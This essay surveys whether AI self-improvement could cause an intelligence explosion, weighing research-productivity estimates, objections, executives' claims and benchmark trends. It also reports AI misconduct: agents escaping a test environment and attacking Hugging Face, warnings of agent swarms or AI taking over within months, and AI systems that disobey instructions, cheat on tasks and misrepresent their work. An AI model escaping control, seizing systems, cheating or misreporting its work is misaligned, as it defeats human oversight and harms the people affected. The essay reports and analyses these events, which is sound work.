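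*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with artificial researchers who each write one paper a month. The first researcher writes two papers, which make the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Ideas still get harder to find, but if the pattern continues, the total time for all the doublings approaches eight months. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

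Ord notes that this equation doesn't really describe an *intelligence* explosion, because A measures how many researchers the chips can run rather than how clever they are. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, but Solomonoff had argued in a postscript that it could be higher for machines, because the parts of one large machine could share everything, while scientists working together can share only what they can put into words.

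In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky described the same problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind can improve itself by using its last improvement. He relied partly on human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and he saw no sign that each increase was worth much less than the one before. Those brains did not direct their own evolution, so he expected a mind that could improve itself to do better. This is weak evidence, since it concerns a single lineage and natural selection favored survival rather than research ability.

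### The record of research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom and his colleagues, who measured an 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law between 1971 and 2014. The productivity of chip research therefore fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible often cite this decline.

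Yet the same figures would favour an explosion if chips had been doing the research, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while the research effort needed doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of performance. When growth is steady, this ratio equals λ/β, so λ was about five times β. For the American economy as a whole, an h of about 3 means that each doubling of research effort produced only a third of a doubling in productivity, and a loop with that ratio would die out.

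Eth and Davidson collected similar ratios for software, mostly from Epoch AI. A ratio above 1 favours an explosion.

| Field | Doublings of performance per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| American economy | about 0.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
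| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| AI chips, 2006 to 2022 | about 5 |
| Transistors per chip, 1971 to 2014 | about 5 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI, but it could be anything from 0.8 to 2.4. It measures research effort by the number of people who published in the field. It is also based on the efficiency of training a system, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends on the efficiency of running one. The figures for chips may be too high, because factories also improved through practice and larger production runs. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared typical gains of 28 per cent a year with 7 per cent annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, and they advise readers to be especially sceptical of the result.

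They raised the software estimates because developers also improve models after the main training run and give them new abilities. They thought each of these might double the ratio, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, since past researchers had ever more chips to experiment with and an explosion based on software alone would not. They put the chance of such an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, provided that AI can fully automate AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody intervenes. Because the range for the ratio includes 1, this evidence can't settle whether the loop would keep accelerating, but it does refute the common claim that falling research productivity rules out an explosion.

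Even a loop that slows down could be dangerous. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month. With a ratio of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. With a ratio of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the equation reaches infinity in less than three months.

### Generation time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Developers train a model, the model helps with research, and they use the results to train the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

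He reasons that if every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, no matter how large those amounts are. Suppose a loop squares A every month, taking it from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million. The doubling time halves every month and approaches zero, but A is finite at every date because each round still takes a month.

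Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite, and A to eventually pass every finite level. The second condition is easy to meet. Even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, A still grows without limit. The first is much stricter. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, no amount of improvement per generation can produce a singularity, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, even gains of 1/n are enough.

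In the standard equation, progress is proportional to A^r, and growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's double-exponential law is a narrow exception. But in a loop made of rounds, growth can easily be faster than exponential without a singularity, and Ord thinks this is the likelier outcome because no generation time can shrink to almost nothing. Some loops do take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software that manages its work, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the model gets better. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

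He considers one course of events quite plausible. AI first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth speeds up. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. The acceleration would be real, but it would last only for the transition between the two periods of exponential growth.

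Few people expected a literal infinity, so Ord's theorem is useful mostly because it shows that forecasters should measure how long each round of improvement takes. The length of the minimum time per round matters more than the fact that a minimum exists. Doubling every three months means 16-fold growth a year, while doubling every week means growth by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion. Both are exponential, but people might be able to keep up with the first. Ord warns that AI research at ten times its present speed would be dangerous even if its curve kept the same shape, because every year would bring a decade of progress.

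His result also makes an explosion harder to recognise. If AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, A would still be finite at every date, though many people would conclude from the first three months that AI was heading for a singularity. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period can't prove that it will or rule it out. Some measures can also reach infinity without an explosion. An infinite time horizon on METR's scale, for example, would mean only that an AI system never failed at the kinds of task METR tests.

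### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the premise of the loop. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and above all a culture, as well as a brain, so a brain can't simply increase its own intelligence. People owe most of their abilities to tools and knowledge from earlier generations. He also noted that most people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve anything exceptional, and that nobody has yet designed a mind better than their own.

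The usual reply is that brains matter a great deal too, because a chimpanzee brought up among people doesn't become a scientist. AI also doesn't have to build a culture from nothing, since language models learn from much of what people have written, which Chollet's argument gave little reason to expect in 2017. His point still counts against the idea that a machine could become vastly more intelligent just by thinking about its own design. Most discoveries require experiments, and these may not run any faster when the experimenter is cleverer.

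Chollet also argued that science is already a self-improving system, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in his view progress has been roughly linear. This is a good argument that β is above zero. But a scientific discovery doesn't produce more scientists the way more efficient software produces more artificial researchers, so the history of science can't show what happens when λ is part of the loop.

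The philosopher David Thorstad made a more systematic case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2022). He argued that an intelligence explosion requires growth to accelerate over a long period, and that a claim this strong needs much better evidence than its defenders have given. He cited the falling productivity of research, bottlenecks, the physical limits of computing, and tasks such as chess and Go, where exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in playing strength.

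Ord's discussion of chess shows why the last of these is less decisive than it looks. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player whose rating rises by the same amount each year multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor each year. Progress in computer chess is therefore linear in ratings and exponential in odds, and nothing about chess makes either scale the right one. The choice of scale can't create or remove a singularity, though, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

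Thorstad's point about evidence seems the strongest. Even if λ exceeds β now, this is weak evidence about systems a thousand times more efficient. Eth and Davidson agree that the ratio must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a fixed stock of chips can run, but they think this limit is far away. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood. The largest AI systems of early 2025 used nearly a hundred times as many in training, so software could improve a lot just by matching the efficiency of human learning. This is a reason to expect several more doublings, though not that they will continue forever.

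### Chips, data and training time

The most serious practical objection is that research requires experiments, which need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Having a thousand times as many artificial researchers would not increase the number of chips they share. If every idea requires a large experiment, most of the researchers would have to wait.

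Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant artificial researchers could also spend far more effort on planning experiments, checking them for bugs and stopping them as soon as the answer is clear.

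It is doubtful that small experiments would be enough. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some of the apparent improvement in software may have come from having more chips. An attempt to measure how far researchers can replace experimental compute was inconclusive, and the disagreement still rests mostly on guesses. To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and computing power, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

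Training time could also slow the loop down, since the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, they can train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. Davidson estimated that retraining would lengthen the path from automated research to superhuman AI by a factor of one to three. Ord replies that the runs will at some point stop getting shorter, which would leave exponential growth. The two positions are compatible, because training time could be short enough to allow a dramatic acceleration and still rule out a singularity.

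AI may also be good at only some parts of the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose computation is divided into two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the total, eliminating the first only doubles the system's efficiency, and then progress stops. They call this a growth spurt. It seems especially likely because AI does best where it can check its answers quickly. It can quickly test whether a program runs faster, but a new design for a whole model is much harder to test. For the same reason, they think AI's progress could plausibly accelerate in programming and mathematics without accelerating in most other work.

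Data could limit progress too, since much of what is counted as algorithmic improvement may come from better training data. Filtering old text helps only once. But developers also train models on practice tasks with checkable answers, and AI systems can help design more of them, so this limit may be less rigid than the limit on chips.

### Whether the loop sustained itself in 2026

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines the strength of the self-improvement loop and the rising difficulty of research into a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger effects in later rounds, and below 1 its effects die out. According to the paper, the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and AI can progress rapidly while it is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips. Fast progress is therefore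 not evidence that the number is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the loop is to this point. They asked whether it could accelerate progress without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient. They put λ/β at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. Making algorithms 15 per cent more efficient therefore takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop sustains itself if a one-point improvement in the model raises research effort by at least that much.

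Nobody has measured this effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still uncertain. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent, which would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and research needs more than engineers' work. They concluded that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

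An average over 16 points may hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. In their note for METR, two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. One of the estimates they cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, λ/β would be about 2, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a loop worth 9 per cent a point would already be sustaining itself. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

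## Who says a takeoff has begun, and in what sense

Some of the people who build AI say that the takeoff has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same on X, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Two months later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, who works for Altman, wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because people use "it has already started" for at least four different claims.

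### Four claims in the same words

The oldest claim is that progress has been accelerating for centuries and still is, in the sense that technology or output grows at a rising rate. The growth rate of output did rise for several centuries, but the world economy now grows by about 3 per cent a year, whereas Roodman's curve requires 8 or 9. Somebody could also have made the same claim in 1850, so it gives no reason to think that anything began recently.

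People may instead mean that progress has recently sped up. To show this, they need a measure, a date, and a growth rate that is clearly higher after that date than before it. Suppose a measure of AI's ability has been doubling every eight months and starts doubling every four. After three months it is only 30 per cent above the old trend, and after eight months it is twice the old trend. If the measurements could be wrong by a factor of two, nobody could be sure of the change for most of a year. Even a clear speed-up might come from bigger budgets and more chips, with little help from AI itself.

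A stricter claim is that AI now speeds up its own development enough to keep the acceleration going, even if companies stopped adding people and chips. AI can help its developers without meeting this standard. If AI tools double the speed of research but better tools bring no further gain, progress stays at two years' worth per year. The acceleration can sustain itself only if each improvement produces at least as much extra research as the next improvement of the same size requires.

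Finally, some people mean that society can no longer turn back, so that governments and companies could not stop or reverse the process even if they agreed to try. This has little to do with growth rates. Rich countries could hardly give up electricity, although their use of it grows slowly, while governments might still be able to shut down data centres during a very fast takeoff.

### Harbingers in 2020

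Because of GPT-3, a few people believed a singularity was months away. In July 2020 a forum user called dmtea put the probability of a singularity within a year at 70 per cent. The forecast covered three kinds of singularity that might arrive together: people editing their own DNA perfectly, a mass switch to blockchain in finance, and AI.

dmtea based the argument about AI on GPT-3's arithmetic. dmtea had tried several ways to make GPT-2 do simple sums and had always failed, but GPT-3 did much better when its input included worked examples. dmtea concluded that the model had a general ability to find and continue patterns, and called it the first "proto-AGI", an early form of artificial general intelligence. dmtea also raised the estimated probability that larger versions of existing systems would lead to superintelligence from under 30 per cent to over 60.

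dmtea predicted that a model 10 to 100 times larger would almost certainly be able to use calculus and trigonometry. Later models can, although developers changed their training methods as well as their size. dmtea was largely right about what the models would learn but wrong about how soon they would transform the world, since July 2021 passed without a singularity.

Other forum users were less impressed. One wanted to reserve "harbinger" for a prototype showing that AI needed no more conceptual breakthroughs, and thought GPT-3 stood out no more than earlier successes such as the Go program AlphaGo. Another pointed out that a fast enough takeoff might have no harbingers. If so, the lack of warning signs would be poor evidence that no takeoff was coming.

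Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* said that the deep learning revolution had begun, but left "sigmoid or singularity?" as an open question for the 2020s. The answer would depend, it said, on how much money companies invested and how fast computing grew. GPT-3 had cost around $5 million to train, a tiny fraction of the cost of the Manhattan Project. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies now spend more, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The investment has therefore arrived, but at this stage a sigmoid, in which growth eventually levels off, would look much the same as a singularity.

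At the end of 2020, several commentators, including the economist Tyler Cowen, made the more modest suggestion that the "great stagnation" might be ending. This was Cowen's name for the slow growth of living standards in rich countries since the early 1970s. The suggestion followed a few months in which researchers produced Covid vaccines in record time, the AI company DeepMind made a major advance in predicting the shapes of proteins, and GPT-3 appeared.

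A cluster of breakthroughs is weak evidence for this claim of a recent speed-up. If such breakthroughs happened at random, once a year on average, about one year in twelve would still have three or more. The end of the stagnation would not be a takeoff either. If output per hour grew by 2 per cent a year instead of 1, it would double in 35 years instead of 70. That would be welcome, but growth that fast has happened before.

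### The singularity as history

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity had already happened. He identified it with the industrial revolution and the long nineteenth century, and thought it was over by the end of 1918. He found that this period had all the features people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially and too unpredictably for even geniuses to forecast. Daily life, ideas and social organisation changed profoundly, old limits of space and time disappeared, and people came to live and work with machines.

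He identified markets and bureaucracies as vast inhuman systems that process information and tend always to expand. He said they treat people as expendable, including the people who run them. He wondered whether science fiction puts the singularity in the future because writers are still half dreaming about what has already happened.

Shalizi called this idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but it exposes a weakness in loose definitions. If a singularity is a period of rapid change that nobody could have predicted, the industrial age surely qualifies. The industrial age doesn't qualify under Vinge's definition, which requires superhuman intelligence, and Shalizi himself said that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way people are. His end date also seems too early, because the world economy grew fastest in the decades after the Second World War.

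The economist Brad DeLong took up the idea with later dates, which avoids this problem. In his account, the British industrial revolution opened up the possibilities between 1750 and 1870, and the period from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns in which people are likely to live in future. On this view "it has already started" is true, but it is not a warning about AI.

By 2022 some people were applying a similar idea to AI. One forum contributor claimed that a slow singularity was already in progress, and later explained that AI was on the early part of an exponential curve and would transform the world within 50 to 100 years. Critics objected that no singularity had happened and that the argument assumed it had. The explanation did turn a claim about the present into a forecast. Another user suggested the name "zoom" for the period in which AI speeds up research by helping people, and "foom"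 for the period in which it improves itself without them. He thought the world was in the zoom period, which was a more careful description than many that followed.

### Altman and Musk

The best-known announcement came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which was building the technology. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He seems to mean that society can't turn back, since nothing can return from beyond a black hole's event horizon. But he also discusses how people should make AI safe and share its benefits, which would be of little use if they had lost all influence over it.

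His evidence supports a weaker claim. He reported that some scientists said AI had made them two or three times as productive, and that AI tools were helping researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system rewriting its own code without people. He also described a loop in which AI's economic value pays for more data centres, and a possible future loop in which robots build more robots. He wrote that progress would obviously be very different if these loops let researchers do ten years' work in one, but he did not claim that this had happened.

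Altman also compared progress to a single smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly's objection to Kurzweil applies here too, because such a curve has no point at which a takeoff starts. The comparison therefore fits the claim of a long acceleration better than it fits the essay's opening claim that the takeoff has started.

Readers easily missed these qualifications. A Fortune newsletter (2025) described the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and suggested that new research might prove Altman right. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead objected, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that the essay was meant to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

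When Altman repeated the claim in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity. The agents had escaped, but they were still working on a task people had set, they couldn't sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson's test is demanding, but it can rule events out. If a singularity can begin while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, as Altman believes, almost any new ability can count as a sign of it.

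Musk has said repeatedly that the singularity has begun. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he compared to an event horizon and called a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). He argued that better algorithms, chips and data were making AI grow exponentially. Exponential growth alone does not show a break with the past or a point of no return. By February he was calling a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity, according to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026).

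His record gives little reason to rely on these announcements. Electrek (2026), a trade publication often critical of him, reports that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, then moved the date to 2026.

Both men benefit if investors believe them. OpenAI spent more on computing in 2024 than it earned, so it depended on investors who expected far more powerful AI. Musk made his January statement as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Their financial interest doesn't make either of them wrong, but neither gave evidence in these statements strong enough to outweigh it.

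### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific claim in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The starting date makes his claim easier to test, but only a few months had passed since then.

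Amodei also wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, by which he meant AI's growing role in research that people still direct. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had used the same term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and had said "We are not there yet". Much of the difference between the two statements lies in the definition, but a reader who compared them might conclude that Anthropic had crossed a historic threshold over the summer.

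Amodei clearly thinks society can still control the pace. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a worldwide agreement. His other reason for slowing down was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk replied to the essay, "Dario is right". That reply seems inconsistent with Musk's statement in January that the world had passed a point of no return.

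Amodei has commercial interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. A slowdown that binds everyone could protect the leader's position, and a warning that a product is almost too powerful can also work as advertising. Karpf wants governments to make the rules because he doesn't trust the industry to police itself, and he rejects the idea that any particular future for AI is inevitable.

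Others thought Amodei's proposals far too weak. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described reactions ranging from "marketing ploy" to a demand that companies stop developing AI. He expected no slowdown, because President Trump had rejected one and Chinese state media had called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. But governments that refuse to slow down may still be able to, so their refusal doesn't show that AI development has become irreversible.

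Whether outsiders can check Amodei's claims matters more than his motives. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators who could contradict him. Neither Altman nor Musk had offered this when announcing the singularity, but Altman then promised that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators.

### People who say it has not begun

The paper by Chan and colleagues is the most authoritative denial that a takeoff has begun. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and say this would differ in kind from the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years. They conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to trigger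 one, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

They also describe what would follow if AI automated all of the research. They cite estimates that each doubling of research effort produces between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of performance in three areas of AI. If the ratio stayed that high and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. For example, if experiments need computing power in proportion to the size of the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion.

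The paper's "largely steady" is in tension with Amodei's "drastically faster", although both appeared in September 2026 and Clark works for Amodei. This may be because Amodei was describing a single summer and the paper several years. Neither text claims that a self-sustaining loop already exists. Several of the paper's authors have a financial interest in AI, but some are academics with no position at an AI company, so the paper is hard to dismiss as marketing.

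The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more deeply. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. People adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, a sudden improvement in AI models could leave most of the economy almost unchanged for years.

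This is a strong argument against expecting a sudden jump in world output. It is weaker inside an AI company, where, as Chan and colleagues note, the people who build a new system can use it in their own research almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that useful research also needs facts from the outside world, which arrive slowly. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far AI can improve before it needs the rest of society to change. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics who do not sell AI, although they have built part of their public reputation on criticising exaggerated claims about it.

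Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is one of the most persistent critics of such claims and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. He dismissed AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and may go on to destroy humanity, as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. He has long argued that language models are unreliable because they lack a proper grasp of how the world works, and that making them larger won't fix this.

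Marcus's complaint about reliability still has some merit, because the best AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. But AI has become much more useful to the people who build it. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they managed only tasks that take a few seconds.

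### November 2026

Several forecasters changed their minds in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The best-known were the AI 2027 team. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. Even they place the intelligence explosion in the future, writing in their subtitle that it "will happen" in 2027.

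At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, according to The Independent. The group has since returned its forecast to about the original date. These changes show that its members respond to evidence, but also that their forecasts depend strongly on a few recent observations.

Paul Christiano's change of view is more striking, because he had been the leading advocate of a slow takeoff. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress and could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he wants developers to pause. He once expected world output to double over a four-year period before a takeover, but it has grown by only about an eighth in the past four years. A takeover that soon would therefore be closer to what Yudkowsky had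 predicted.

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He thinks some people are overreacting and others should have changed their minds months earlier. He also warns that a small difference in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when AI reaches a given level.

Google's leaders have begun to say similar things. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Brin meant that Google's researchers and models were working together on the next models. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. Investors like to hear this, and it describes AI that helps people rather than a loop that runs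 without them.

In a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Such limits make sense only if full recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived and governments can still prevent it. He thinks people can still control how fast AI develops, but he called stopping or pausing its development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

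## What the measurements show

To enforce a legal speed limit like Amodei's, governments would have to measure how fast AI is progressing and how much of that progress AI itself causes. The same measurements would show whether a takeoff has begun. As of late 2026, they show that AI's abilities have improved faster since 2024 and that AI leads a quickly growing share of the research at one top company. They don't yet show the speed-up repeating, and economic growth has hardly changed.

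### Three patterns

In a steady trend, the doubling time stays the same. A one-off speed-up shortens it once, and growth then continues at the new rate. In a self-sustaining takeoff, the doubling time keeps getting shorter because of AI's own work.

Suppose again that a measure of AI's ability has been doubling every eight months and that the next doubling takes four. If the speed-up is a one-off, every later doubling also takes four months. In a takeoff, each later doubling might take a quarter less time than the one before, so the next two would take 3 and 2.25 months.

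| Months after the change | Steady trend | One-off speed-up | Self-sustaining takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 8 | 29 |

After eight months, ability in the takeoff is only about a third higher than after the one-off speed-up, and most measures of AI are too imprecise to detect that difference. After a year, ability in the takeoff is 3.6 times as high. Observers can therefore notice a speed-up well before they can tell whether it will repeat.

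If the doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, the takeoff column would reach infinity in month 16. But Ord points out that a hyperbola might fit only briefly and still describe growth across a very large range of abilities.

Bigger budgets and more chips can also shorten doubling times, so shorter doubling times alone don't show that AI is speeding up progress. To show that, researchers have to estimate how fast progress would have been with the same people and chips but no AI assistance. Estimating this is much harder than timing doublings, and few of the available measurements include such an estimate.

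### Epoch's index and METR's horizons

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure of ability, a steady exponential trend appears as a constant gain in points per year. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In September 2026 it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. This pattern fits a one-off speed-up, because in a takeoff the rate would have kept rising.

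Epoch AI's trend estimates are a better guide to acceleration in this index than the gains between a few selected models. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023; o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 142.3 in December 2024; GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025; and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The gains between them are about 9, 12 and 16 points a year, which suggests acceleration. But the first interval includes both the slower and the faster period, and the second lasts only eight months, so an error of two points could put its rate anywhere from 9 to 15.

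The timing favours a sceptical reading of the speed-up, which began around when developers started training models to reason at length. People came up with that idea, and it could be a one-time gain. Those who believe a takeoff has begun can answer that AI only recently became useful enough to speed up research. Amodei dates the change to the summer of 2026. If progress had doubled in pace for three months, the index would be less than four points above its trend, and one unusually good model could produce the same gap. The index data are not yet enough to confirm or refute Amodei's claim.

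In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These periods overlap, so fast growth in the last two years lowers all three figures, and a single change in 2024 would be enough to produce this order without repeated shortening. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are about four months, longer than METR's 89 days. Some of the apparent speed-up may also come from the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian described, because the best systems passed through its easy stretch in those years.

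METR has since run out of sufficiently long tasks. To measure a system's horizon, it needs tasks that the system fails about half the time. If the system completes nearly all of them, METR can say only that the horizon is at least a certain length. For Claude Mythos Preview, that minimum was 16 hours. Going from GPT-5's three and a half hours to 16 takes about 2.2 doublings, and the two systems were about seven months apart. The doubling time was therefore at most about three months, which fits the 89-day trend, but it could have been much shorter. Longer tasks would settle this, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

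Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both point to faster progress since 2024, so the speed-up is unlikely to be just an artefact of one scale. The two measures are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models, and a one-off speed-up fits both at least as well as a takeoff does.

### A singularity on a Tuesday

Some people have skipped the question of pattern and fitted a curve that has a singularity built in. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from early 2026, shows how little data this takes. The author collected five series: scores on the MMLU exam, the number of tokens a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, and the share of code that the programming assistant Copilot writes. The author then fitted the same kind of hyperbola to each:

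y = k/(T − t) + c

T is the date of the singularity, and k and c fit the curve to each series. The resulting date was a Tuesday in 2034, and the post includes a countdown precise to the millisecond.

Only the count of papers supports that date. For the other series, the fit keeps improving as T moves further into the future, because a hyperbola with a distant T is almost a straight line over the years in the data. The Copilot series has only two points, and since k and c can take any value, the curve passes through both whatever T is. When a reader found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, the author corrected them and the date didn't change.

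The author acknowledges these weaknesses and concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. This conclusion also goes too far, because the tokens-per-dollar series is on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth, and MMLU scores can't rise above 100 per cent. The growing number of papers about a fashionable topic may well level off too.

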